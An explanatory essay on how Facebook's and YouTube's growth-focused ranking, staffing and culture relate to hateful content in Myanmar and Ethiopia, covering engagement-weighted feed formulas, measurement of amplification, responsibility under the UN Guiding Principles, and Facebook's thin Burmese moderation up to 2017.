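# Growth-First Product Culture at Social Media Firms and the Spread of Harmful Content in Myanmar and Ethiopia

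## How a feed chooses what people see, and the claim in dispute

Facebook is a social network that Mark Zuckerberg and fellow Harvard students started in 2004. Its parent company was also called Facebook until October 2021, when it became Meta. The service is free, and most of what people see there is user-generated content, such as posts, comments, pictures and videos. Meta makes its money from advertising, so its income rises with the number of users, how often they return and how long they stay. The company built its products around those numbers, and YouTube, Twitter (now X) and others did something similar. UN investigators, human rights groups, former employees and scholars have since argued over what part this focus on growth played in mass violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

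The first took place in Myanmar, also known as Burma, a mostly Buddhist country in South-East Asia that the military ruled for decades. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in the west of the country, and the authorities have long restricted their movement, schooling and health care. In August 2017, an armed Rohingya group attacked security posts. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), the security forces then killed thousands of Rohingya and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh.

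The second took place in Ethiopia, a federation in the Horn of Africa whose regions largely follow ethnic lines. In November 2020, war broke out in Tigray, the northernmost region, between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that ran the region. Eritrean troops and forces from neighbouring Amhara fought on the government's side. By some estimates, the war had killed several hundred thousand people by the time of the peace agreement in November 2022.

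### From one user's post to another user's screen

Facebook's main screen is the News Feed (Meta now says just "Feed"), a stream of posts that software selects and orders separately for each user. Some selection is hard to avoid, because each user has more than 1,000 posts available per day on average, according to a Facebook engineering post (Facebook, 2021), and few people scroll that far. The steps described in that post have changed little since, judging by Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026.

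The software first collects candidate posts, starting with every post that the user's friends, groups and Pages have shared since the user last logged in. (A Page is a public profile, usually for a business, a news outlet or a politician.) The software can also include older posts that the user never got to. It can even include posts the user has already seen if they have since set off a lively conversation among friends, so a post people argue about can be shown again.

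A lightweight model then cuts the selection to about 500 posts, and the company runs what it calls integrity processes, which check for posts it should show less widely. Larger models estimate how likely the viewer is to like each remaining post, comment on it, share it or respond in other ways. Meta has more than 100 such models, according to its *Ranking and Content*. The models base their estimates on past behaviour. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the software looks at what people similar to the viewer did when they saw similar posts.

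Last, the software adds the estimates up into a single number per post and sorts by it, with some adjustment so that the viewer doesn't get five videos in a row. The sum has a simple form:

score = (weight of action 1 × predicted probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × predicted probability of action 2) + … and so on for every action.

In an invented example, a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's wedding photo, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of resharing it with their own contacts. For a rumour about a neighbouring community, the chances are 5%, 6% and 4%. If every action has a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.23 and the rumour 0.15, so the photo ranks higher. If comments and reshares have a weight of 5 and likes stay at 1, the photo scores 0.35 and the rumour 0.55, so the rumour ranks higher even though the predictions are the same.

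The weights are a product decision. A model can learn from data how likely a comment is, but someone at the company has to decide how much a comment counts compared with a like, and that depends on what the company wants more of. Facebook says it surveys users about which posts and interactions they find meaningful or worth their time, and sets the weights accordingly. Narayanan describes weights that staff defined by hand, which Facebook overhauled in 2018 and changed again later. The two accounts are compatible, but surveying viewers about whether a post was worth their time leaves out the people the post is about.

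Other platforms work similarly. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, and thumbnails became lurid; it then switched to expected watch time. A file published with Twitter's 2023 code weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, according to an analysis by Solomon Messing cited in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). The audit itself covers X's 2025 update of the code, which contains 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default. X does not publish the values it actually uses, so outsiders can read the formula without knowing which behaviour it rewards. X released newer code in January 2026 that also ranks by predicted engagement, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*.

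A small difference in a post's score can greatly change how many people see it, because those who see it may reshare it and expose others. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that any one user would see it. A 10% cut barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% cut shrank it tenfold. The model is very simplified, and he warns against taking the particular numbers seriously, but it seems right that reach can change abruptly with ranking.

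Platforms also suggest content that the user never asked for. Facebook uses a parallel process to add posts from unfamiliar Pages and groups to the Feed, and this process predicts, among other things, how likely the user is to join a group, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. YouTube chooses which videos to suggest next from its entire catalogue. These suggestions have a more lasting effect than a single ranking decision, because once a user joins a group, its posts become ordinary candidates for the Feed every day afterwards.

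### Hosting, failing to remove, amplifying

A platform hosts a hateful post when it stores the post and lets the author's followers find it, as it does with billions of other posts. It fails to remove the post when the post breaks the platform's rules or the law but stays up, perhaps because no one on the staff reads the language or because no one acts on a user's report. Moderation means finding such posts and removing, limiting or labelling them.

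In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, the lawyer Daphne Keller uses "amplification" for features, such as ranked feeds and recommended videos, that give a post more exposure than basic hosting or transmission would. Demotion is the opposite, in which the platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people.

A platform can amplify harmful posts, fail to remove them, or both. One with excellent moderators may still amplify posts that stay just inside its rules, and one that does not rank posts at all may leave a call to murder online for months. Critics and defenders of Facebook often argue about different things, with critics describing its recommendation system and defenders pointing to the number of posts it has deleted.

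### Extra reach compared with what?

How much extra reach ranking gives a post can depend on what the ranked feed is compared with. Suppose a Page with 100 followers posts a hateful rumour at eight in the morning. In a time-ordered feed, newer posts bury the rumour by lunch and 20 followers see it. In a ranked feed, a dozen early comments raise its score, it stays near the top all day, and 60 followers see it. Ranking has tripled its reach compared with time order. Huszár and colleagues measured amplification this way in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), using groups of users on each kind of feed and a scale where equal reach is 0%. The rumour would score 200% on that scale.

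Suppose that half of the followers found the Page only because Facebook suggested it. Without suggestions, the Page would have 50 followers and time order would have reached about 10 of them, so the same 60 readers would be a sixfold increase. Or suppose the Page posts forty times a day. In time order, its posts would fill its followers' screens. A ranking rule against repetition would show fewer of them, so ranking would appear to have reduced the Page's reach. Time order isn't neutral, because it favours whoever posts most and has no defence against spam, as Tech Policy Press pointed out in *What Will Amplification Mean in Court*.

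Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, show that measuring amplification against a feed in time order can mislead. They simulated 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution and gave some of them an undeserved boost for 50 rounds, during which each user had a 5% chance of following any account that appeared on screen. They then compared the accounts' reach with what they would get in time order. When the continuing boost was small, the favoured accounts seemed to get less reach than they should, and even a very large boost barely showed. These accounts had already gained so many followers that they also did well in time order, so the comparison left out their earlier advantage. A study that finds little amplification against time order may therefore have missed amplification that came earlier through suggestions.

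Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, conclude that there is no correct baseline and that researchers should state which one they use. They propose counting how many times people saw a post, ignoring likes and shares, and comparing two algorithms while holding users' behaviour constant. That last condition is hard to meet because people adapt to a new feed, sometimes over three to six months, and publishers change what they write. Outsiders can rarely do any of this without the company's data. Human Rights Myanmar, in *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), tried to measure the amplification of hatred in the country but gave up after months of monitoring, mainly because the platforms disclosed too little. Only Meta, then, could supply the most direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar in 2017.

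### The claim and the answers to it

The charge against the company has two parts, and they need different proof.

(a) Growth goals shaped ranking, and this kind of ranking favoured hateful posts. Showing this requires some evidence of why the company chose its ranking weights and that hateful posts reached more people than they would have under a reasonable alternative ranking.

(b) Growth goals took Facebook into countries before the company could keep it safe there. The baseline problem hardly arises for this claim, because the evidence is about the number of users, the number of staff who could read their languages, the quality of the detection software and the warnings that reached head office.

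Either claim could be true without the other. Amnesty International asserts both, saying that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" incitement against the Rohingya and that the company's staffing for Myanmar before 2017 was wholly inadequate. For the claim about algorithms, it relies on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. One memo, from August 2019, said that optimising for engagement was a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourish on the platform. The memo is good evidence about the product in general, but weaker evidence about Burmese-language feeds two years earlier.

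Defenders of the company, and some scholars critical of it, have several answers. One is that armies and politicians misused the platform. They certainly used it. Amnesty itself describes people linked to the Myanmar military flooding Facebook with incitement, and the commander-in-chief denying on his own page that the country had any Rohingya. Facebook made a similar argument in 2018, when it admitted that it hadn't done enough to prevent its platform "from being used to foment division and incite offline violence". In saying so, it conceded something close to (b) and nothing about (a). But a general's post went through the same scoring as everyone else's, and knowing who wrote it doesn't establish how widely the ranking spread it.

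Another answer is that old hatreds and state propaganda caused the violence. Amnesty was already reporting on abuses against Muslims in Rakhine in 1992, twelve years before Facebook existed. The state also had its own outlets for propaganda, and in November 2016 one of its newspapers printed an opinion piece that likened the Rohingya to fleas. In Ethiopia, the war had political and military causes unrelated to any feed. This is a serious objection to the claim that Facebook caused the violence. It is a weaker objection to Amnesty's narrower claim that Facebook made a bad situation more dangerous, though it makes the size of any such effect very hard to estimate.

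Narayanan thinks the choice between blaming users and blaming the algorithm is a false one, because the outcome depends on both. Users choose what they share, and the feed's predictions come from their conduct, so a rumour that nobody cared to comment on would score close to nothing under any weights. In the example of the wedding photo and the rumour, the probabilities came from the viewer's habits and the weights came from the company. Narayanan adds that the company's usual tests would miss the harm. Engineers try a change on a random set of users and measure whether they return to the app more or less often. Users who enjoy a false story will come back, and damage that falls on everyone, including people with no account, doesn't show up as a difference between the groups.

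### Cause, contribution and linkage

Much of the argument over responsibility uses terms from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 but which are not binding law. Under Principle 13, companies should avoid "causing or contributing to adverse human rights impacts through their own activities". They should also try to prevent or mitigate harms directly linked to their operations, products or services through a business relationship, even if they haven't contributed to those harms. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, stressed in a letter (Ruggie 2016) that causing, contributing and being linked are distinct situations, each with a different responsibility. He was writing about labour rights, but the point is general.

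A clothing brand, for example, causes harm if it locks the fire exits in its own factory. It contributes to harm if it halves a supplier's deadline at the last minute, knowing that the supplier will make its staff work through the night. It is only linked to harm if the supplier secretly gives the sewing to children, against the contract and without pressure from the brand. A company that causes or contributes to harm should help to provide a remedy, such as compensation. A company that is only linked should use what influence it has to stop the harm, but the principles do not require it to pay.

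The dispute is over whether Facebook contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. No serious party says that the company caused the killings, which soldiers and militias carried out. If it merely hosted their posts, linkage seems the better description. If its own ranking gave those posts extra reach, that is the company's own activity, and the case for contribution is much stronger. Leaving posts up after repeated warnings falls somewhere in between, and people who accept the principles can disagree about it in good faith. The terms were still unsettled in 2017, when the law firm Debevoise and the consultancy Enodo circulated a discussion draft, *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked*, to define them. Amnesty found that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm, directly by amplifying hatred of the Rohingya and indirectly by enabling and encouraging the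 military that attacked them. It concludes that Meta owes the survivors a remedy. When Amnesty asked what the company had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from spreading such hatred, Meta declined to say, citing pending lawsuits.

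## 2004–2016: Growth becomes the measure of success

Both parts of the charge start from growth goals that Facebook adopted between about 2006 and 2012, when few people in Myanmar or Ethiopia could get online. Its reasons for adopting them had nothing to do with either country.

### A feed, and a team to grow it

In 2005 Facebook users had to visit a friend's profile to see that friend's updates. In 2006 the company launched the News Feed, which put friends' updates on one screen. Many users were furious, and some called the product manager, Ruchi Sanghvi, the devil, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016). Zuckerberg posted a reply, and the company kept the feed. That same year Facebook, which had started as a site for students, let the general public join.

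By 2008, Facebook's growth had stalled at around 90 million users. *The People Deliberately Killing Facebook*, a critical post on the blog Where's Your Ed At, cites the journalist Steven Levy's history *Facebook: The Inside Story* for both the stall and Zuckerberg's remark to Levy that the company had "hit a wall". Chamath Palihapitiya had joined in 2007, in a role that Balfour's *Why "Growth?"* places somewhere between product, marketing and operations. He now proposed a group that would work only on growth. In *'Inside Story' Sheds Light On Facebook's Effort To Connect The World*, Levy told the NPR interviewer Davies that the group wanted to reach a billion users as fast as it could, a number that seemed unthinkable at the time. Levy said Palihapitiya gathered some of the company's best people, who sat apart from everyone else and went further than Silicon Valley then thought acceptable.

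The group's main idea was to treat growth as a matter of product design instead of marketing. Naomi Gleit, one of its longest-serving members, discusses this shift in Growth.Talent's *Naomi Gleit on Meta's Early Growth Playbook and the Power of Disagreeability* (2026). The team changed Facebook itself so that people's ordinary use of it drew in others or gave them a reason to come back.

Some of the team's methods were standard practice, such as trying to push Facebook pages up Google's search results so that people who looked up their own names would find the site. Palihapitiya described an odder method to Levy, in which people without an account might find a "dark profile" bearing their name and, if they signed up, the team would fill their feed at once so that they'd stay. Facebook has since denied using such profiles this way, and Levy says he found contradictions on the point. In May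 2008 the company also introduced People You May Know, which suggests new contacts. It became one of the most important tools for building the network, according to Gizmodo, but some users complained about it to a US federal agency.

Translation matters more for Myanmar and Ethiopia. Facebook let users translate the site into their own languages instead of hiring translators, and staff sometimes refined the result, mostly for large countries. Levy told Davies that in some smaller countries Facebook was running in the local language when nobody at the company could speak it, so no employee could police what people posted. Volunteers could add a language at almost no cost, but moderating it would have required paid staff who could read it. A team judged only on user numbers had no reason to wait until such staff were hired.

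### Seven friends in ten days

In a lecture that Coconote transcribed, a member of Facebook's growth team called retention the most important thing for growth. Analysts measure it by plotting the share of people who joined at the same time and still use Facebook each month. If the line levels off, each new group adds to the total number of users, but if it keeps sinking towards zero, new sign-ups merely replace the people who leave.

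According to a retelling by 25iq (2017), Palihapitiya's group then looked for differences between users who became engaged and users who didn't, and set a target of getting every new user to seven friends within ten days. Other firms had similar rules. Twitter wanted new users to follow a certain number of accounts and have some of them follow back, and LinkedIn wanted new users to make a certain number of connections within a certain number of days.

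The target of seven friends in ten days was less exact than it looks. People who add friends that quickly may already be keener than the rest, in which case pushing a reluctant newcomer to seven friends won't make that person stay. The investor Andrew Chen thinks ten friends in twelve days would have worked as well, because such a rule is meant to give a team one clear aim (*How do you find insights like Facebook's "7 friends in 10 days"*). With that aim, an engineer could show a new sign-up page to some users and the old one to others, and see which group found friends faster.

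It is hard to know how much of Facebook's growth the team caused. The lecturer conceded that everyone in the world wanted the product, and that nobody could test how it would have grown without a growth team. What the company paid attention to matters more here. Palihapitiya recalled in *Facebook Growth Focus* (2018) that from 2008 to 2011 growth was "the only thing we talked about" at every level of the organisation. He had built the team and was not a neutral witness, but others' accounts point the same way. On 14 September 2012 about 100 people, including Zuckerberg, crowded onto the growth team's floor to watch a counter pass one billion users, according to a magazine feature preserved in news303's *Facebook* (2012).

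### Likes, EdgeRank and what rose to the top

More friends meant more posts to choose among. In 2009 the company added the Like button and began to order posts by a formula. Two Facebook engineers presented that formula, EdgeRank, at the company's developer conference in April 2010, according to Social Media Today's *The Complete Facebook Success Formula Every Marketer Should Know*. An "edge" was any interaction with a post, such as a like, a comment or a tag. For each viewer, the software worked out

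score = the sum, over all edges, of (affinity × weight × time decay).

Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who had interacted with the post, based on messages, profile visits and comments between them. The weight depended on the type of interaction, and time decay reduced the value of older ones. Facebook didn't publish the real values, but invented numbers can show how the formula worked. If a close friend (affinity 0.9) commented on a post (weight 4) an hour ago (decay 0.8), multiplying these gives 2.88. A distant acquaintance (0.1) who liked it (weight 1) yesterday (0.3) adds only 0.03. If five more close friends then join an argument under the post, its score rises about sixfold, whatever the argument is about.

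EdgeRank scored interactions that had already happened, whereas the later system predicts what the viewer will do. Lars Backstrom, who managed the News Feed ranking engineers, said in 2013 that Facebook had dropped the EdgeRank name about two and a half years earlier and moved to machine learning, with as many as 100,000 weights (MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*). Affinity, weight and time decay were still among the factors. Facebook therefore had a feed that favoured posts people reacted to well before the Rohingya crisis of 2017 and the new weights of 2018.

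Growth goals may have shaped that choice, and Levy thinks rivalry with Twitter did. He told Davies that around 2008 and 2009 Zuckerberg was obsessed with Twitter and made Facebook friendlier to posts that spread fast. This is one journalist's interpretation, though Zuckerberg gave him nine interviews. Likes and comments are also a sensible guide to what people want to see. By early 2012 users were producing 3.2 billion of them a day, more information than any survey could have supplied.

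### "Move fast and break things"

When Facebook filed to go public in 2012, Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, described the company's habits in a letter to future investors. He called its approach "the Hacker Way", which meant building something quickly, releasing it and learning from what happened. Staff had painted "Done is better than perfect" on the walls. Another saying was "Move fast and break things", which he explained with the idea that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough".

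Facebook engineers could build a prototype instead of arguing for one, and release it before it was finished. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and he wanted Facebook to do the opposite. Its testing system could try out thousands of versions of the site at any time, and the results counted for more than anyone's seniority ("Code wins arguments"). This is a good way to find out which version of a page loads faster or gets more comments, because engineers can undo most mistakes within hours. But withdrawing a feature doesn't undo harm outside the site, such as the effects of a rumour that has already reached a village.

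In a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 over whether social media harms young people, Zuckerberg testified that the motto described a technical approach to software and "never applied" to users' well-being (Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026)). Brian Boland, a former vice-president who spent 11 years at the company, told the same jury that it was "a cultural ethos", according to Digitpatrox's *The executive that helped build Meta's ad machine*. He remembered employees finding a sheet of paper on their desks with a question about what they would break that day.

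The 2012 letter supports Boland on this narrow point. Just before introducing the motto, Zuckerberg wrote that his examples so far had all come from engineering, but that the company had turned them into five values "for how we run Facebook", one of which was moving fast. So the motto was more than a coding rule, but neither the letter nor the testimony shows that anyone used it to justify a danger to users. More likely, people didn't ask whether moving fast put users in danger.

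In 2014 Facebook replaced its motto "move fast and break things" with "move fast with stable infrastructure". Engineers now had to keep the servers running and the software dependable while they released new features. The change addressed breakage that slowed Facebook itself down, but it kept the emphasis on speed. It did not change how the company judged a launch or address how a launch might affect people outside the test.

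### Why growth came first

In 2008, it was reasonable for Facebook to put growth ahead of most other things. A social network becomes more valuable to its users as more people join, which economists call a network effect. Ten people can form 45 pairs of friends and twenty can form 190, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections. Wei, in *Status as a Service (StaaS)*, calls this effect a flywheel, because each new user makes the service more attractive to the next. The process can also reverse, so a network that falls behind may lose users.

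Facebook had rivals that could start that reversal. In June 2011 Google launched Google Plus, a close copy of Facebook that it connected to Gmail and YouTube. Facebook responded with what staff called a lockdown, and a clock in the office counted down the time they had left. Palihapitiya credits the years of talk about growth with preparing employees for it. Boland testified that the company never held a lockdown over user safety during his time there.

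In the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2012), Facebook told investors that it had 901 million monthly users, up 33% in a year, and that most of its revenue came from advertising. The first risk it listed was that users might leave, stop joining or engage less. The first item in its strategy was to expand the number of users "across all geographies", and it named Brazil, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea as examples of large markets where it had room to grow.

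Investor pressure explains less than it might seem to, though, because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. The same prospectus warned buyers that he would control key decisions. Shareholders could sell if growth slowed, but they could not outvote him. He also told them that they were joining a social mission and that "we make money to build better services". If he had wanted to open new countries more slowly, he would have faced a lower share price and angry investors, but he would have kept his job.

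Meta says that growth and safety go together. Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that a community where people don't feel safe "is not sustainable" and that its members eventually leave for another, according to WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). This is partly true, since many websites have failed because of spam and abuse. But it depends on people having somewhere else to go, and network effects make leaving hard. The incentive to keep users from leaving also doesn't protect people whom other users endanger.

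### From a company goal to an engineer's decision

Executives' goals affect a feed only if they reach the people who write its code, and lawyers in the 2026 trials presented much evidence of how this happened. They showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of raising the time people spent by double-digit percentages (*Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*). One email, which Good Morning America (2026) dates to 2016, set the goal at 12% over three years. Zuckerberg agreed that the company once had such goals but said that he later decided against them and told teams to focus on usefulness.

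Former staff say the company acted quickly on Mark Zuckerberg's priorities. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," said Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Boland said that Zuckerberg announced priorities at all-staff meetings and made them clear to everyone.

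Suppose, hypothetically, that the company wants to increase time spent by 12% in three years, or a little under 4% a year. The feed team takes on part of that target, and an engineer on the team needs results to show for the year. She tests a warning that appears before people reshare an unverified rumour. Time spent falls by 0.2% in the test group, and the company has no measure of how the rumour affects the people it is about. Her manager asks her to try something else, and the warning is never launched, even though no one has decided that safety doesn't matter.

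Performance reviews tie such targets to people's careers. In a 2022 review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Meta's Instagram, gave his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. The review came years after the goals that Zuckerberg said he had abandoned. Internal documents also included a projection that daily Instagram use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg described time as a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable. When the plaintiff's lawyer asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted, he said this could be true but he didn't think it applied. Anger and fear can also hold people's attention, so time spent on hateful content isn't reliable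 evidence that people find it valuable.

Béjar and Boland were witnesses against Meta, so their accounts call for some caution. Béjar agreed under cross-examination that the company employed hundreds of people on safety, many of them very capable, and Boland had not worked on the teams that studied young users. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million (ABA Journal, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*), while the states whose case Béjar testified in settled with Meta for $17.1 billion (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Both cases were about American teenagers. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal (2026), in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, that nobody really disputes that Meta sought engagement, but that plaintiffs still have to show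 it caused the harm. Anyone applying these documents to Myanmar or Ethiopia would also have to show that it caused harm there.

### "The Ugly"

In 2016 Andrew Bosworth, one of Facebook's longest-serving executives, defended the company's pursuit of growth in an internal memo titled "The Ugly". He posted it a day after Facebook Live showed the killing of a man in Chicago. Connecting people, he wrote, might help someone find love or prevent a suicide. It might also lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack, but Facebook connected people anyway. He wrote that "the ugly truth" was that the company considered "anything that allows us to connect more people more often" to be good. He argued that this justified all the work on growth, including "questionable contact importing" practices and the "subtle language that helps people stay searchable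 by friends". 9to5Mac's *Newly-revealed 2016 internal memo says Facebook growth justified* and Santa Clara University reproduce passages from the memo.

BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth said that he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it, and that he had wanted to provoke a debate about how the company grew (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*). After the leak he deleted the original post. Zuckerberg told the site that he and most people at Facebook had disagreed strongly with it. "We've never believed the ends justify the means," he said. He added that connecting people was not enough by itself and that the company had changed its mission in 2017 to reflect this (BuzzFeed News, *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*).

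Critics often quote the memo as if it were company policy, which is unfair if Bosworth and Zuckerberg were telling the truth about it. But even a provocation has to start from something colleagues would recognise. The memo's practical details, on importing contacts and keeping people searchable, describe work the company was doing and fit what Palihapitiya told Levy. Bosworth also wrote that growth was perhaps the only area where the company's metrics gave a true picture, and he can't have been alone in thinking so at a firm that had spent years refining those metrics. The memo is poor evidence that executives accepted deaths for the sake of growth, but better evidence that by 2016 someone senior could see the conflict between growth and safety clearly and expected colleagues to see it too.

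### YouTube and the billion hours

Zuckerberg's personality doesn't fully explain Facebook's focus on growth, because Google-owned YouTube had a different founder and product but a very similar goal. In 2013, a year after it began ranking videos by watch time, YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of having people watch a billion hours a day by the end of 2016 (Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). That is about 114,000 years of viewing every day.

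When Susan Wojcicki took charge of YouTube in 2014, the company was a third of the way to its goal. In a passage quoted in BoffoSocko's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, she recalled that some people thought the goal would "break the internet", but she believed "such a clear and measurable objective" would energise people. She said it gave the technical staff "a North Star". YouTube reached the goal in October 2016.

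In 2019 the Bloomberg reporter Mark Bergen published what more than twenty current and former YouTube employees had told him about those years. According to Bloomberg, Wojcicki and other executives were unable or unwilling to act on warnings about extreme and misleading videos because they were too focused on viewing time. A former engineer said he had suggested leaving up videos that came close to breaking the rules but no longer recommending them. YouTube rejected the idea in 2016, then adopted something similar in January 2019, according to The Verge Today. Executives feared that such changes would hurt engagement, according to TechSpot. The engineer said he was confident that the executives had been "deeply wrong".

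This proposal is the closest parallel to what critics say about Facebook, because it concerned recommendations and would have deleted nothing. Its later adoption suggests that it was workable, though perhaps less so in 2016, when software for spotting borderline videos may have been worse. The evidence for why managers refused it is weak, because it is largely one engineer's word. Another critic, Micah Schaffer, wrote YouTube's early policies but left long before the billion-hour goal existed, so he could describe the early culture but not the managers' decision.

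YouTube disputed this account. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform" (MediaWell, *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well*), and its product chief had said the week before that the company had "made great strides". The spokesperson's claim may well be true of the average extreme video, since most videos of any kind get few views, but the worry is about the few that reach large audiences. Bergen cited data from the firm Moonshot CVE showing that fewer than 20 channels spreading anti-vaccine theories had reached over 170 million people (Boing Boing (2019)).

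Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, defended the goal before the Los Angeles jury in 2026. He said YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, and that endless scrolling is a sign that its recommendations have failed (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer noted that Goodrow's pay had risen with the share price. Goodrow may be sincere about value, but the company had set its target in hours. A manager weighing the engineer's proposal in 2016 could compare the viewing hours it would probably lose with a target due in a few months, but had no comparable figure for the harm it might prevent.

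## 2011–2017: Facebook spreads through Myanmar

Facebook's growth team had spent years learning how to win and keep users, but it hardly needed those skills in Myanmar. The army had ruled the country since 1962 and censored everything in print. When a nominally civilian government took over in 2011, only 0.23% of the population used the internet, according to Amnesty International, and about four in five of those users already had Facebook accounts.

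In 2013 the new government opened the phone market to two foreign companies, Telenor from Norway and Ooredoo from Qatar. The price of a SIM card soon fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, mostly on a smartphone with internet access. The phones generally came with the Facebook app installed, and shop owners would often set up an account for the buyer. Phone companies began to offer Facebook without data charges. Lars Erik Tellmann, who ran Telenor's business in Myanmar until 2018, told Reuters that Telenor did this entirely on its own initiative and that "Facebook should be sending flowers to me".

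Facebook was the only site many people used. They got their news, messages and videos there, and even the government used it for official announcements. Few had experience judging what they read online, and they tended to trust a service full of friends and relatives. Matt Schissler, an academic who was living in Yangon, the largest city, describes Meta as having a "de facto monopoly" in the years just before 2017.

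Free Basics, Facebook's programme for poorer countries, reached Myanmar only in 2016. It gave mobile users free access to Facebook and a few other services. Facebook launched it with the state-owned operator MPT, alongside Flex, a free text-only version of Facebook. Amnesty dates the launch to July, while Myanmar Internet Project's *Rohingya Crisis*, an account by local digital rights activists, dates it to May. Telenor and Ooredoo never joined. Free Basics ended in 2017 after the government changed its regulations, although Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Poor Prebuttal to “Careless People”* says it lasted two years. Amnesty says the programme aided Facebook's growth, which is probably true, but the site had about 10 million users in Myanmar by June 2016, so most of them had joined without it.

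Phone companies and customers were responsible for most of Facebook's spread in Myanmar, which weakens the charge that the company pushed its way into a dangerous country. The evidence is much stronger that Facebook could see millions of people joining and did little to make the service safe for them.

### Seven million users, four reviewers

Estimates of the number of Facebook users in Myanmar vary. Pixel Envy cites a New York Times report of 2 million in 2014 and 30 million in 2017. The 2017 figure is hard to believe, because only about 26% of a population of some 50 million was online that year, and Reuters counted 18 million active users in 2018. The table uses the more plausible counts from Reuters, Amnesty International and the Myanmar Internet Project.

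| Date | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Rules and tools in Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 1 million | no record of any | none |
| Mid-2014 | up to 2 million | 1 | none; reporting tool by the end of the year |
| November 2015 | about 7.5 million | about 4 | interface, reporting tool and rules |
| Mid-2016 | about 10 million | not disclosed | the same |
| 2017 | no agreed figure; 18–20 million in 2018 | not disclosed | the same, plus a failed attempt at automatic slur detection |

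Four reviewers for 7.5 million users meant about one for every 1.9 million, and the actual number of reviewers may have been lower. Former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams writes that Facebook had two Burmese speakers in 2015 and added two more for the week of the November election.

The first reviewer of posts from Myanmar was a contractor in Dublin. Most of the others worked in English in Manila, where the consultancy Accenture ran a moderation centre for Facebook. One of them told Reuters that when a report of hate speech came in a language they couldn't read, they would say so and "the client had to solve that", referring to Facebook. Former reviewers also said they had been trained to err on the side of leaving posts up.

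Software couldn't fill the gap. Computers store text as numbers, and the international standard, Unicode, gives each character its own number. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font that used some of the same numbers for different characters. A slur typed in Zawgyi and the same slur typed in Unicode therefore looked alike on the screen but were different strings of numbers to a machine, and a filter built for one would miss the other. Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond* describes the company still working on the switch to Unicode after the crisis. Facebook had no classifiers for Burmese in 2017, meaning no models trained to flag hate speech in the language. Its translation tool was no better. Reuters found a post from August 2017 urging readers to kill every Muslim they saw, which Facebook rendered into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow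 in Myanmar". (The company said that it used a different system to detect hate speech.)

Facebook relied on users to report harmful posts, but they had trouble doing so. Until 2015 the site's interface was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. According to Wynn-Williams, some people used unofficial versions of the app that had no button for reporting a post. Other users' reports had no effect. Reuters documented a case in which users shared a photograph of an aid worker 229 times with a caption calling him a traitor to the nation. Activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that Facebook had rejected the report because it concerned the photo and not the caption. Sharif, a Rohingya educator, told Amnesty that he had reported hateful posts more than 100 times since 2014 without result.

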